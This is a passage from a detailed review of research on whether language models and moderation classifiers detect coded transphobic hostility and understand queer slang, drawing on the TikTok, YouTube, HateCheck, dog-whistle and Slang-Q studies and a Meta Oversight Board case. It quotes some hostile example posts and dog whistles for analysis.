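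(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²)

The improvement on celebration posts is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the interval with examples and definitions (0.71 to 0.87) lies well above the zero-shot interval (0.29 to 0.48).

Because each set-up labelled the same posts, a stricter check can count only the posts whose result changed. The model found 41 more celebration posts than before. Readers can't tell from the recall figures how many posts it newly found and how many it newly missed. But even in the least favourable case, with 60 newly found and 19 newly missed, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 tries.

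The gains on hostile posts are much weaker. For transmisogyny, the model found four more posts. Even in the most favourable case, where it gained four and lost none, this could easily be luck, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The gain was two posts for anti-transmasculinity and three for all hostile posts together. Refutation falls in between, with a net gain of ten posts. That is convincing if the model lost none of the posts it had found before, but unconvincing if it lost ten and gained twenty.

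The study also cannot show which kinds of hostility are hardest for the model to detect. Leitner and colleagues say that the zero-shot model fails to find transmisogyny and anti-transmasculinity, and they relate this to wider patterns in how society treats trans women and trans men. They could be right about society, but the recall scores of 0.54 for transmisogyny and 0.65 for right-wing content have heavily overlapping uncertainty intervals. The highest zero-shot recall, 0.80 for the TERF category, comes from detecting four of five posts. Some posts also count in more than one category, since the 52 hostile posts have about 91 hostile sublabels in total.

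### Could the test have flattered the model?

The confidence intervals account only for chance in which posts were sampled. Several features of the study's design could also have distorted the results.

The retrieved examples may have come from the posts under test. Leitner and colleagues describe a store of annotated examples and report scores for all 300 labelled posts, but mention no separate pool for the examples. If the examples came from the 300 and nobody excluded the post being classified, its closest match would be itself, with its correct label. This probably didn't happen across the whole set, because recall for hostile posts fell from 0.62 to 0.58 when the examples were added, and a model given the correct labels should have done much better. However, occasional copies, or several videos by one creator, might have inflated the gain on supportive posts.

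The zero-shot row combines eight prompts, while the other rows use only the one that did best on these same 300 posts. Part of the rise in supportive recall from 0.28 to 0.58 might therefore come from dropping seven worse prompts. The results don't include the best prompt's score without examples, which would be the right baseline. The later rise from 0.58 to 0.76 isn't affected, since both set-ups use the same prompt.

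TikTok descriptions usually contain hashtags, so the model could have relied on ones like "#transisbeautiful" and ignored the transcript. I expect any model to do this to some extent, but hashtags can't have determined the zero-shot results, because two thirds of the sample had at least one supportive hashtag and the model still missed most supportive posts. A simple rule based only on hashtags would have been a useful comparison.

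The labels treated as correct are mostly one person's judgement. The abstract mentions hired annotators, but the methods section describes two researchers on the project, both trans or nonbinary and experienced in trans activism. One labelled all 300 posts, and the other labelled 50 of them as a check. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.64. If those 50 posts had the same mix of labels as the full set, the two disagreed on about 11.

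The agreement between the main annotator and a colleague using the same codebook suggests how well a model could do. On the same measure, LLaMA 3's agreement with the main annotator comes to about 0.24 zero-shot, 0.40 with examples, and 0.49 with both examples and definitions. Even the model's best score was lower than the colleague's, though the human figure is rough because it is based on 50 posts.

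### Did the model misunderstand the posts or the labels?

Leitner and colleagues see the low recall on celebration posts as another example of LLMs struggling with gender-queer in-group language, as Dorn and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs. They describe a "schism in perspective" between trans experts and the model's training data. The taxonomy reflects the view of many queer people that living openly is itself a form of resistance.

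A simpler explanation is that the zero-shot prompt didn't define the labels. Someone who fully understood the tomato post and liked its author might still call it neutral, because "pro-trans" ordinarily suggests taking a side.

The pattern of errors fits this explanation well. The model labelled most of the missed supportive posts "neutral", as it would if it used the everyday meaning of the word. Overall supportive recall (0.28) was lower than recall for any of the three supportive sublabels, so the model missed a larger share of supportive posts without a sublabel than of those with one. The reconstructed counts imply that at least 33 of the missed posts had no sublabel. These posts did not celebrate trans life, refute an attack or mention a wider cause, and many may have counted as supportive mainly because no other category in the taxonomy fit them.

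Adding definitions to the examples raised recall for celebration posts from 0.61 to 0.80. A sentence explaining that hobby videos count as celebration clarifies the category but doesn't teach the model any slang, so the improvement suggests that the model had missed some posts because it didn't know what the category included.

The labels don't explain every error. Refutation posts, which argue openly against anti-trans claims, are supportive by any definition, yet the zero-shot model missed 20 of 36. The transcripts may be part of the reason. TikTok users often reply by attaching their own video to a clip of the person they disagree with, and Whisper's transcript did not mark where the speaker changed. An invented example would be "They're rushing kids into this. Rushing? I waited four years for a first appointment." Without speaker marks, it is hard to tell which view the creator holds.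 Leitner and colleagues suspect that software that detects speaker changes would improve the results.

Text transcripts also omit anything that appears only on screen. If the tomato video had a pop song as its soundtrack, the transcript would contain only the lyrics. Newer models can also process video. De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Classification*, found that such models were competitive with human annotators at identifying subtle kinds of sexism in Spanish social media videos, but struggled when visual cues conveyed several kinds at once. Although the study covers a different form of hostility in a different language, it suggests that text-only results from LLaMA 3 could understate what current systems can do.

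A direct test would add the definitions to the zero-shot prompt, leave out the retrieved examples and change nothing else. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) uses this design for hate speech in general, adding a benchmark's own definition of hate to the prompt. If supportive recall on the TikTok posts rose to about 0.7, the labels would be the main problem. If it stayed near 0.3, Leitner and colleagues would have a much stronger case.

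My guess would be a large jump for celebration posts and a smaller one for refutation.

### Definitions do not help every model

The same explanation doesn't fit reclaimed slurs. Dorn and colleagues gave the LLMs a definition of harm in every prompt, and the models still flagged many harmless in-group posts. A definition can't supply the speaker's attitude, which a model has to work out to judge a reclaimed slur. It doesn't have to do this to apply the TikTok codebook to the tomato post, where it only has to recognise that a trans person is talking about a hobby.

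Chance and Chang tested the effect of adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The labels from GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation model and Google's Gemma 2 moved closer to community members' labels. Llama 3.1's labels changed about as often, but more of the changes were wrong than right. The models also copied wording from the definitions into their explanations. Words from the definition of reclaimed use appeared even where a model had labelled a slur derogatory, which suggests that the definitions changed the models' explanations more than their interpretation of the posts.

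*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that more detailed definitions sometimes helped models catch more hate speech and sometimes mainly reduced false alarms. A platform would have to test a definition on its own posts to learn which effect it has.

More recent models also have trouble following a given definition. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four LLMs the same texts under three rules, covering offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for doing harm. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the texts that broke the wording rule but only 33% of those that broke the intent rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% and 25%, respectively.

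Some of that gap may come from the answer key. Zhang and colleagues built it by having GPT-4.1 score each text and applying fixed thresholds, with human checks on a sample. But the models also often gave the same answer under two rules that called for different ones, particularly the rules on intent and on instructions. A newer model with the TikTok codebook in its prompt might therefore do better than LLaMA 3, but it could still apply its own definition of "anti-trans" instead of the codebook's.

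### What other datasets leave out

Other tests of transphobia detection don't report errors in enough detail to check the TikTok results. In *Automated Detection of Mainstreamed Transphobic Content on YouTube*, Channon and Mathieson (2025) trained a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small, older language model, and ran it on 49,005 comments from five channels. It flagged 7,965 as likely transphobic. The researchers sorted these into nine narratives, including child safety, the definition of "woman" and the mocking of pronouns.

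The classifier had an overall F1 of 0.922, but Channon and Mathieson don't report recall for each narrative. They looked for narratives only among comments the classifier had already flagged, so a narrative it usually missed would look rare. Misgendering, for example, made up only 3.5% of the data. They describe it as the hardest kind to label because a reader often needs the video to know whom "he" refers to, so its true share could be much higher.

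Tests for memes are even coarser. The task in *MemeScouts@LT-EDI 2026* (2026) uses three labels: homophobia, transphobia and neither. A meme that mocks transphobia gets the label "neither", just like an unrelated meme, so the task doesn't measure whether a model recognises support.

HateCheck, a widely used set of 3,728 short test cases, separates several kinds of hateful and harmless language. According to *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), 357 of the hateful cases and 106 of the harmless ones concern trans people. HateCheck uses hundreds of identical sentence templates for seven groups, so researchers can check whether a model misses hostility towards trans people more often than the same hostility towards, say, Muslims or women. But it treats trans people as a single group, so researchers can't use it to check whether models overlook attacks on trans men more often than attacks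 on trans women.

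## Why does hostility without slurs go undetected?

Coded hostility leaves out the target, the author's attitude, or both, so the reader has to infer what a slur makes explicit. Toxicity classifiers can barely do this. LLMs sometimes can, but most direct tests on trans-related codes used systems that are now several years old.

### Four ways to leave out the hostile word

People who share a code can hide which group they mean by replacing its name, or a slur for it, with an unrelated word, symbol or abbreviation. Mendelsohn and colleagues describe how white supremacists on the forum 4chan swapped racial slurs for company names such as "Skype" and "Yahoo". To anyone who doesn't know the code, such a post looks like a strange complaint about software. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists six common devices in Chinese and English hate speech: irony, metaphor, pun, abbreviation,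 idiom and argot (the private vocabulary of a community). The TikTok hashtag "#ywnbaw" is an abbreviation, and the pest-control post relies on a metaphor.

Hostility without slurs can be hidden in phrases that also have an innocent meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues adopt an account from two linguists in which the speaker sends a literal message and also a signal about what kind of person is speaking. Listeners who recognise the signal combine it with the message to infer the covert meaning. For example, "adult human female" is an ordinary definition of "woman", but it is also a slogan of the British campaigner Kellie-Jay Keen, and people who know the slogan take it to mean that trans women are not women. Many gender-critical people say this openly, so when they use the phrase, its meaning is disputed but not hidden.

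Hostile comments can express concern for women or children instead of the expected contempt. An invented example is "As a mum, I just want to know who is sharing the changing room with my daughter." If this is hostile, the hostility lies in the unstated premise that a trans woman in a changing room is probably a predator. But some people who write this are asking about privacy, and the words alone don't show which is meant. In *Laugh Reacts to Law and Order*, Australia's Online Hate Prevention Institute analysed comments about trans women and found many that presented exclusion as common sense, safety or biological fact. People make similar insinuations about other groups. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) gives the example of a remark that a woman who rose quickly at work "must really know how to communicate with male bosses".

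A commenter can deliberately misgender someone with only a pronoun. "He played well today" is a compliment under most football videos but may be an insult under a video of a trans woman. Even a reader who has seen the video may not know whether the commenter wrote "he" by mistake or on purpose.

### Why high scores on open abuse prove little

*Leveraging Large Language Models in Detecting Anti-LGBTQIA+ User-generated Texts* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested five LLMs on 4,299 comments from YouTube, Reddit and X, of which 1,256 were hostile. The prompt contained no examples or definitions. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled 86.6% of the comments correctly, compared with the 71% it would have got right by labelling every comment "normal".

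The paper also lists a "true positive rate" for each model, but it equals the accuracy in every row. This happens when researchers average recall over both classes in proportion to their size, so it isn't the recall for hostile comments. The other published figures make it possible to calculate that recall. If *h* is the share of hostile comments, *r* the recall for them and *f* the false positive rate, then

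accuracy = *hr* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)

For DeepSeek-V3, *h* is 0.292 and *f* is 0.160, so *r* is 0.93. Precision calculated from these quantities matches the published precision for all five models, which suggests the calculation is right.

| Model | Accuracy | Hostile comments caught (calculated) | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.866 | 93% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.863 | 94% | 17% |
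| GPT-4o mini | 0.838 | 95% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 0.820 | 97% | 24% |
| o1-mini | 0.769 | 90% | 28% |

The models caught almost all the hostile comments, and most of their errors were false alarms. DeepSeek-V3 missed about 89 hostile comments and wrongly flagged about 487 harmless ones.

Most of the hostile comments were easy to spot. Four forms of one anti-gay slur appear 688 times in the 1,256 hostile comments, which also contain a lot of swearing and death wishes. The most common form of the slur appears 418 times in the hostile comments but only 20 times in the comments that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong. Nguyen and colleagues don't report results for hostile comments without slurs. If one hostile comment in ten were coded, a model could miss all the coded ones and still catch 90% of the hostile comments, the same share that o1-mini caught.

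Current models also do well on open abuse of trans people. In September 2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four LLMs on HateCheck. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) was between 0.953 and 0.966. None missed hateful sentences about trans people significantly more often than the same sentences about other groups, though two did miss more sentences about women. Most of HateCheck's hateful sentences name their target and state the hostility outright, so a model needs little knowledge of the world to classify them.

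### Older systems and coded speech

In *The subtle language of exclusion*, Lu and Jurgens (2022) tested Perspective on tweets with few slurs, looking for what they called "TERF" rhetoric. They sampled tweets about gender and trans issues in equal numbers from trans-friendly users, random users and users on a blocklist that trans activists maintained. They labelled 580 tweets themselves, counting a tweet as TERF rhetoric if it contained a bad-faith argument, a concern about trans women in women's sport or a biological argument for excluding trans women. Of these tweets, 34.4% met the definition.

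One paraphrased example predicts that people will demand more rigorous research on the ethics of fancy shoes than they did "for men in women's sports". The sentence contains no insult, and a reader has to infer that "men" means trans women.

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective had a recall of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.44. Its AUC was 0.52. AUC is the probability that a system scores a random tweet from the target class higher than a random tweet from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. Changing the threshold would not have helped, because Perspective ranked the tweets almost at random. RoBERTa, a small language model that Lu and Jurgens trained on most of the labelled tweets, reached an AUC of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.68.

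These figures are rough because the test set had only about 58 tweets, a tenth of the data. The labels are also uncertain because the annotators agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For instance, they disagreed about the tweet "Gender is a form of oppression, which only serves the patriarchy", which could come from someone who thinks only sex is real or from someone who wants more gender fluidity.

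Perspective's low score also comes partly from a difference in definitions. A calm argument that women's sport should exclude trans women may not be toxic by Perspective's definition, even if it clearly meets the one Lu and Jurgens used. A platform that relied on Perspective would have missed most of these tweets, but Perspective was arguably working as its developers intended.

Models did much better when they looked beyond a single tweet. Lu and Jurgens also tried to predict which users were on the activists' blocklist, and a model that combined users' recent tweets with the accounts they followed had an F1 of 0.93. This task was easier, though, because the model drew on up to 100 tweets per person. An intermediate model that judged one tweet at a time wrongly attributed about 45% of other users' tweets on the same subject to blocklisted users. A filter with this fault would flag trans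 people for discussing their own lives or replying to an attack, so Lu and Jurgens oppose using their tools for automatic bans.

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, knew the coded meanings of dog whistles. Their glossary has 340 dog whistles, 73 of them transphobic. They asked the model what each one meant using twelve prompts, some of which defined "dog whistle" and some of which hinted that the meaning was secret. One of the researchers checked all 5,760 answers.

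When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 about dog whistles, it gave the covert meaning in 53.2% of its answers about racist ones, 46.2% for antisemitic ones and only 22.9% for transphobic ones, the lowest of the twelve categories they compared. Most of the dog whistles it missed were informal ones from the internet, especially symbols such as the spiderweb and cherry emojis, which their glossary lists as transphobic. The team suggests that many transphobic codes were too recent to be common in the training data, and that people often put them in screen names and profiles instead of posts.

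The prompt affected GPT-3's results as much as the subject did. Across the glossary, GPT-3 found the covert meaning in 8.5% of answers to the most basic prompt and in 54.3% when the prompt contained both a definition and the hint. A moderation prompt rarely points to a suspicious phrase and asks for its secret meaning, so even the 22.9% probably overstates how often GPT-3 would have noticed these codes in ordinary posts.

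Some of GPT-3's "wrong" answers are also disputable. The glossary gives the covert meaning of "sex-based rights" as "Trans people threaten cis women's rights" and takes its explanation from a critic's blog post. A model that described sex-based rights as legal protections for women would have failed that item, although many people who use the phrase would accept that description. This objection applies less to the emojis, which have no literal political meaning.

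In a second experiment, Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck and filled the gap in each with a standard group name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective scored the dog-whistle versions lower for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic. Slurs also scored lower on average than standard group names, perhaps because Perspective didn't recognise some of them as group names. Only the term changed, so the lower scores show that Perspective depended on recognising the target even when the rest of the sentence was openly hostile.

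### Concern in YouTube comments

Channon and Mathieson's classifier flagged 7,965 YouTube comments, but only about 150 contained a term from their list of derogatory words. The researchers counted key terms for each of nine narratives. The narrative about children, which included claims about abuse, medical treatment and schools, accounted for over 36% of the total. Arguments over the definition of "woman" made up over 33%, and women's rights and safety almost 13%. The rest was split among mental health, pronouns, religion, derogatory terms, detransition and conspiracy theories.

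Many commenters presented themselves as worried parents, with phrases like "as a mother", and complained that people called them transphobic for asking legitimate questions. Channon and Mathieson argue that this language of care makes hostile ideas acceptable to a wider public and keeps them from triggering moderation rules. Video creators used milder language than commenters, tending to say "predator" rather than "pedophile". The researchers think this was partly to avoid losing advertising or having videos removed.

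The comments can't show how common coded hostility is compared with open abuse. Channon and Mathieson chose five commentators known for content they consider transphobic, and collected the most prominent comments still online in May 2024. The researchers acknowledge that YouTube may already have removed the comments with slurs, or that people may avoid slurs to escape moderation.

The figure of 7,965 is also uncertain. The classifier tended to label any comment about trans people transphobic, and it missed conspiracy theories and misgendering. Channon and Mathieson defined transphobia broadly, as any negative attitude towards trans people because they are trans, and counted arguments for keeping women's sport or changing rooms single-sex as transphobic. A gender-critical reader would accept that many of these comments oppose trans inclusion but deny that they are hostile.

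### Newer models and implicit hate

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to report separate results for dog whistles about trans people. In the TikTok study, LLaMA 3 missed about a third of hostile videos even with examples and definitions, but the study counted coded and open hostility together. Studies of implicit hate in general offer the best available clue to how newer models would handle these dog whistles.

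In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (January 2026), Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements. Over 98% of ToxiGen's toxic texts express hostility indirectly. They drew 100 texts about each of six groups, including LGBTQ people. With ordinary prompts, including ones with examples or step-by-step reasoning, the model found only 42% to 59% of the hateful texts.

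They then let the model consult a second copy of itself when it was unsure. The second copy received Wikipedia material about the group and answered from that group's perspective. Recall rose to 0.75, so the system still missed a quarter of the hateful texts. Balanced accuracy was 0.86, which implies that it passed about 97% of the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash could evidently interpret many of the hateful texts it had previously let through when it was given background information and prompted to consider the group's view.

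The difference between implicit and open hate does not explain all of the large gap between this recall and the scores above 0.95 on HateCheck. The HateCheck test used newer models, and ToxiGen's labels come from crowd workers judging statements that can be ambiguous. A fair comparison would run the same model on both collections.

Wei and colleagues tried a simpler aid, adding descriptions of their six devices to the model's input. This improved detection in Chinese and English, but they used 2023-generation models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They don't appear to report results for hostility towards trans people.

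### How a Polish post survived twelve reports

The moderation failure involving the Facebook post with trans-flag curtains that "hang themselves" is unusually well documented because Meta had to explain each step to the Oversight Board. The Board published its decision in January 2024. Automated systems and human reviewers handled the post as follows.

| Stage | Automated systems | Human reviewers |
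|---|---|---|
| Twelve reports | Closed ten, including every report for hate speech | Reviewed two reports made under the suicide and self-injury policy and found no violation |
| Three appeals | Closed the two made under the hate speech policy | Reviewed one under the suicide and self-injury policy and upheld the decision |

The automated systems closed the first hate speech report because they gave the post low scores for severity and virality (how widely it was spreading). The post had fewer than 50 reactions. They then closed later hate speech reports as duplicates. Meta does this to keep decisions consistent, but here one poor severity score determined the outcome of all those reports. The author's biography, "I am a transphobe", broke Meta's rules on its own, and the Board thought the systems could have used it when scoring the post.

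The human reviewers could act on hate speech even though the reports reached them under a different policy. Meta told the Board that their decisions followed "a strict application of our internal guidelines". Its hate speech policy protects people but allows attacks on concepts and institutions, and Meta normally treats an attack on a flag as an attack on a concept. After the Board selected the case, Meta reconsidered and reasoned that a concept can't hang itself, so the post had to be about trans people, and that the joke referred to their suicide rate.

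To reach this conclusion, a reader has to connect the colours with the flag, the flag with trans people and the hanging curtains with suicide, and then read "spring cleaning" and a heart as approval. A list of known codes would not have helped. Experts who advised the Board called the Polish phrase about curtains "a veiled transphobic slur", but curtains don't appear to be a recurring code for trans people. The person who posted it seems to have made the joke up, or at least not to have drawn on established code words.

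The Board concluded that the policy already banned the post and that the main problem was enforcement. It recommended that Meta tell reviewers to treat a flag as representing a group of people when a post contains an attack. In its *Polish Post Targeting Trans People*, Meta agreed only to assess this idea and warned that treating flags as people without further clues could lead it to remove legitimate speech. A post criticising a flag's design or a decision to fly it over a town hall would be an example.

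The case shows how software and people can both miss coded hostility. It can't be used to estimate how often they do, because it involves a single post, which the Board selected to examine how accurately Meta enforces its hate speech policy.

### Not knowing, not applying, not prohibiting

A missed post lowers recall by the same amount whatever the reason. A model could fail to flag the pest-control post for three different reasons.

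- It might not know that the flag stands for trans people.
- It might know this, and know that pest control kills vermin, but still take the post for a complaint about rats.
- It might explain the insult perfectly and pass the post anyway, because the policy forbids attacks on people and the post mentions only a flag.

A researcher could separate these failures by asking a model what the flag means, what the author is implying and whether the post breaks the policy. None of the studies above used all three questions on the same posts. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, comes closest because it distinguishes identifying a word as in-group language from working out what it means.

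GPT-3's answers about transphobic dog whistles are the best evidence that models haven't learned the code, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that. For 80.3% of all the dog whistles in the glossary, GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in response to at least one prompt, so it had often learned a meaning that most prompts failed to bring out. Newer models were trained on more text and have probably learned more of the codes. But training data can't include jokes invented after it was collected, and for posts like the one about curtains a model has to infer the meaning from general knowledge.

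A model that knows a coded phrase still has to decide what the phrase means in each post. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) collected examples of dog whistles so that researchers could train and test models on this task. One example is "soy", which is usually a food but which some people use to call liberals weak and effeminate. Flagging every use would catch many harmless posts, since the innocent meaning of a dog whistle is often the more common one.

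Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a few real posts. In a tweet with the hashtag "#IStandWithJKRowling", the model identified the covert message about trans people but attributed it to the wrong words. In another tweet, it connected a row of coloured hearts with the women's suffrage movement but not with opposition to trans inclusion, the meaning given in the glossary. Two tweets can't establish an error rate, but they show that a model can find the coded phrase and misread its meaning, or recognise the meaning and attribute it to the wrong phrase.

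The explanations that models gave in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* show that some could recognize an attack on a protected group but didn't do so consistently. They dismissed a hateful sentence about women as personal dislike of one individual, but called the same sentence an attack on a protected group when it was about trans people or another group. Hy4 Preview did this in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hostility towards women. It also passed a sentence claiming that more immigrants in government would ruin the country, classifying it as political commentary. A model could easily treat hostile claims about trans people's influence on schools the same way, but the study didn't test that.

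The remaining failure comes from the written policy. Adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt made one model miss more hostility towards immigrants, whom the definition doesn't list.

Meta's rules had a similar effect on two videos that users reported in 2024. One showed a woman confronting a trans woman in a women's bathroom, and the other showed a trans girl winning a sports competition, with a caption that called her a boy. According to the NZ Herald, Meta left both up because neither specifically called for the exclusion of trans people. The Oversight Board agreed with the decision, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*. Under these rules, even a model that fully understood both videos would have had to leave them up.

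## How well do LLMs understand queer slang?

A model will pass posts that use a hostile code it can't recognize, and it may flag unfamiliar friendly slang or overlook the support that slang expresses. Understanding slang involves three abilities: defining a term, telling which sense it has in a particular sentence, and judging whether the sentence is harmful. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

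Many trans people use "egg" for someone who is trans but hasn't realised it yet. A model that can give this definition still has to distinguish it from the literal meaning in "I burnt an egg this morning". Recognising the slang also isn't enough to judge whether a post is harmful. Two invented posts both use "egg" in the slang sense, but "I was such an egg at school, I joined the drama club for the dresses" is a fond memory, while "That school is hatching eggs by the dozen and nobody dares stop it" accuses teachers of making children trans.

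### Defining a term

In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) tested whether LLMs can define queer terms. They gathered 118 terms from earlier research, community glossaries and Wiktionary, and sorted them into three overlapping categories. Identity terms include "enby" (a nonbinary person) and "afab" (assigned female at birth). Slang terms, such as "beard" (someone who poses as a gay person's partner), are used mainly in queer communities. "Intersectional" terms, such as "slay" and "tea", are also common in African-American English or among fans of a show or band.

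For example sentences, they searched 185,795 entries from Urban Dictionary, a website where users write their own definitions and examples. The search found 3,184 sentences. They removed 1,833 in which the term had an unrelated meaning and 327 with harmful or vulgar content. The remaining 1,024 sentences, which cover 77 of the 118 terms, make up the dataset, Slang-Q. (The paper's introduction gives 1,204, but the subtraction supports 1,024.)

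The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Each had to define a term in one to three sentences, using four prompts:

- the term alone, with the model addressed as "a language expert"
- the term alone, with the model addressed as "a queer internet slang expert"
- the term and its example sentence, addressed to the language expert
- the term and its example sentence, addressed to the slang expert

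Denitto and Savoldi used two automatic measures to compare the answers with reference definitions. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, so it penalises a good paraphrase. BERTScore turns each word into a vector that reflects its meaning in context and pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, so it should reward a paraphrase.

BERTScore was 0.85 or 0.86 for every model and prompt. The researchers also read 200 answers, 50 for each combination of two models and the two most different prompts, and found very large differences.

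| Model and prompt | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, term alone, language expert | 0.16 | 0.85 | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, term and sentence, slang expert | 0.18 | 0.86 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, term alone, language expert | 0.14 | 0.85 | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout, term and sentence, slang expert | 0.16 | 0.86 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

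Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from getting a quarter of the definitions wrong to getting none wrong, but its BERTScore rose by only 0.01. One reason for the small rise is that definitions resemble each other whatever they define. "A person who feels little or no sexual attraction" and "a person who shows great skill at something" both briefly describe a kind of person and share several words, but only the first is the queer sense of "ace".

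Length also affects the score. Before the main test, Denitto and Savoldi had GPT-5.5 rewrite each reference definition at three lengths without changing its meaning. The longest versions had a BERTScore of 0.924 and the shortest 0.896. This gap of 0.028, due to length alone, is nearly three times the difference between the best and worst results in the main test. A model could also lose points for a correct answer if it added a second valid sense or explained the example sentence.

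The paper reports that all models scored below a "human" BERTScore of 0.91. That score measures how closely GPT-5.5's rewrites of the reference definitions match the originals. The study didn't ask people to define the terms from memory, so the result doesn't show that the models did worse than people would.

The manual check is much better evidence, though it is small. By the Wilson interval, 50 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true rate as low as 93%. The check also added both an example sentence and a hint about queer slang, so it can't show which helped the models more.

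Some of the "incorrect" definitions were sensible answers to a question asked without context. A language expert asked only to define "bear" could reasonably describe the animal, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly gave the everyday senses of "ace" and "fruity". Other errors showed gaps in knowledge. Llama 4 Scout invented a meaning for "afab", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave "enbian" a Chinese origin. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" when given only the word, but both worked out its meaning from the example sentence.

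Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have seen some of the sentences before. In a quiz where models had to pick the original sentence from slightly altered copies, it showed signs of having memorised 57% to 62% of the sample, compared with 11% to 17% for the two Llama models and none for Qwen3. Urban Dictionary prints its examples next to definitions, so a model that had memorised an example had probably seen a definition too. Memorisation can't explain most of the improvement, because Llama 4 Scout also improved greatly but showed much less sign of it.

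For moderation, the more serious limitation is the choice of sentences. Denitto and Savoldi removed harmful sentences and those whose tone was truly ambiguous, so the models only had to interpret friendly or neutral uses. Urban Dictionary users also write examples to illustrate a meaning, whereas people rarely explain their vocabulary in ordinary posts. In the example for "closeted", a man announces that he is "a deeply closeted gay man".

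A moderation system usually gets a post with no hint that it contains queer slang. The third prompt comes closest to that situation, but the manual check didn't cover that prompt, and the automatic scores can't show how many definitions were wrong.

### Picking the right sense

Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, started with a much longer list of 695 terms and looked for them in places where people use slang without explaining it. They collected 197,958 sentences, 58% from Reddit, 35% from podcasts and 7% from the subtitles of queer films and television shows. Most of the sentences turned out to be irrelevant, because words such as "mother" and "read" usually have their ordinary meanings. (To "read" someone in queer slang is to point out their flaws, often playfully.)

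The team therefore needed a model to filter the sentences before people labelled them. They gave the model a term, its definition and a sentence, and asked it to rate how well the definition fitted, from 1 to 5. The model didn't need to know the slang beforehand, so the test measures only the second ability.

In the first version of the study, OpenAI's o3-mini agreed well with three human annotators overall (average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75) but poorly on about 42% of the terms. One of these terms was "anticistamines", a pun on "antihistamines" and "cis" that some trans people use for feminising hormones. Although the prompt contained the definition, o3-mini gave the lowest rating to all three published examples, including one about calling hormone therapy by this name. It made the opposite mistake with "cunt", which can mean "amazing" in queer slang. It gave this definition the highest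 rating for "hahaha you're a clever cunt!", where the word has its usual sense.

For the expanded version of August 2026, Veloso and colleagues chose GPT-5 Mini, which had a micro-averaged F1 of about 0.78 on 250 sentences. This score pools the results for all labels and normally equals the share of correct answers when each item has one label, so GPT-5 Mini chose the wrong label for roughly one sentence in five.

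On another 250 sentences, the same model's F1 ranged from 0.83 to 0.86 depending on the prompt. The best prompt included a warning that queer slang often has ordinary senses too. Yet the model's alpha was only 0.11 to 0.15, close to chance. A high F1 and a low alpha can occur together if one answer is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 sentences use the ordinary sense, a model that always answers "ordinary" is right 90% of the time but has an alpha of about 0. Alpha may also be low for a technical reason, such as averaging over terms with only a few sentences each. Either way, an F1 of 0.78 or even 0.86 is less impressive when most sentences have the same answer.

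LLMs can do better at this kind of task. In *From Utterances to Networks*, Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026) tested four small open models on the private vocabulary of Reddit communities, such as "ASOS" for the novel *A Storm of Swords*. When given a comment, one term and its definition, the models had F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.93. They also saw the community's name and up to two earlier comments in the conversation, whereas SLAyiNG's sentences are isolated and at most 30 words long. When the models had to check a comment against a whole glossary, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.84. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the longer input, which often led the models to add unrequested commentary.

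These scores aren't directly comparable with those on SLAyiNG, because the terms, labels and mix of senses differ. They do suggest that a small model can handle the choice between two known senses when it has enough context, and that some of the errors on SLAyiNG may come from short sentences or rare terms.

LLMs have trouble with new terms in any community's slang. 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’* describes a 2025 study in which LLMs didn't recognise "sigma" and "ate that up", which were popular with children at the time.

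### How familiar is the language?

Veloso and colleagues also measured how well language models predict queer slang, which gives an idea of how much similar text the models have learned from. They used bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(*P*) / *B*

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to a text, and *B* is the text's length in bytes (one byte per character in plain English). A lower number means the model predicted the text better. Suppose a model gives "slay" a probability of 1/256 in some sentence. That is 8 bits over 4 bytes, or 2 bits per byte. If the probability rises to 1/16, the result falls to 1 bit per byte.

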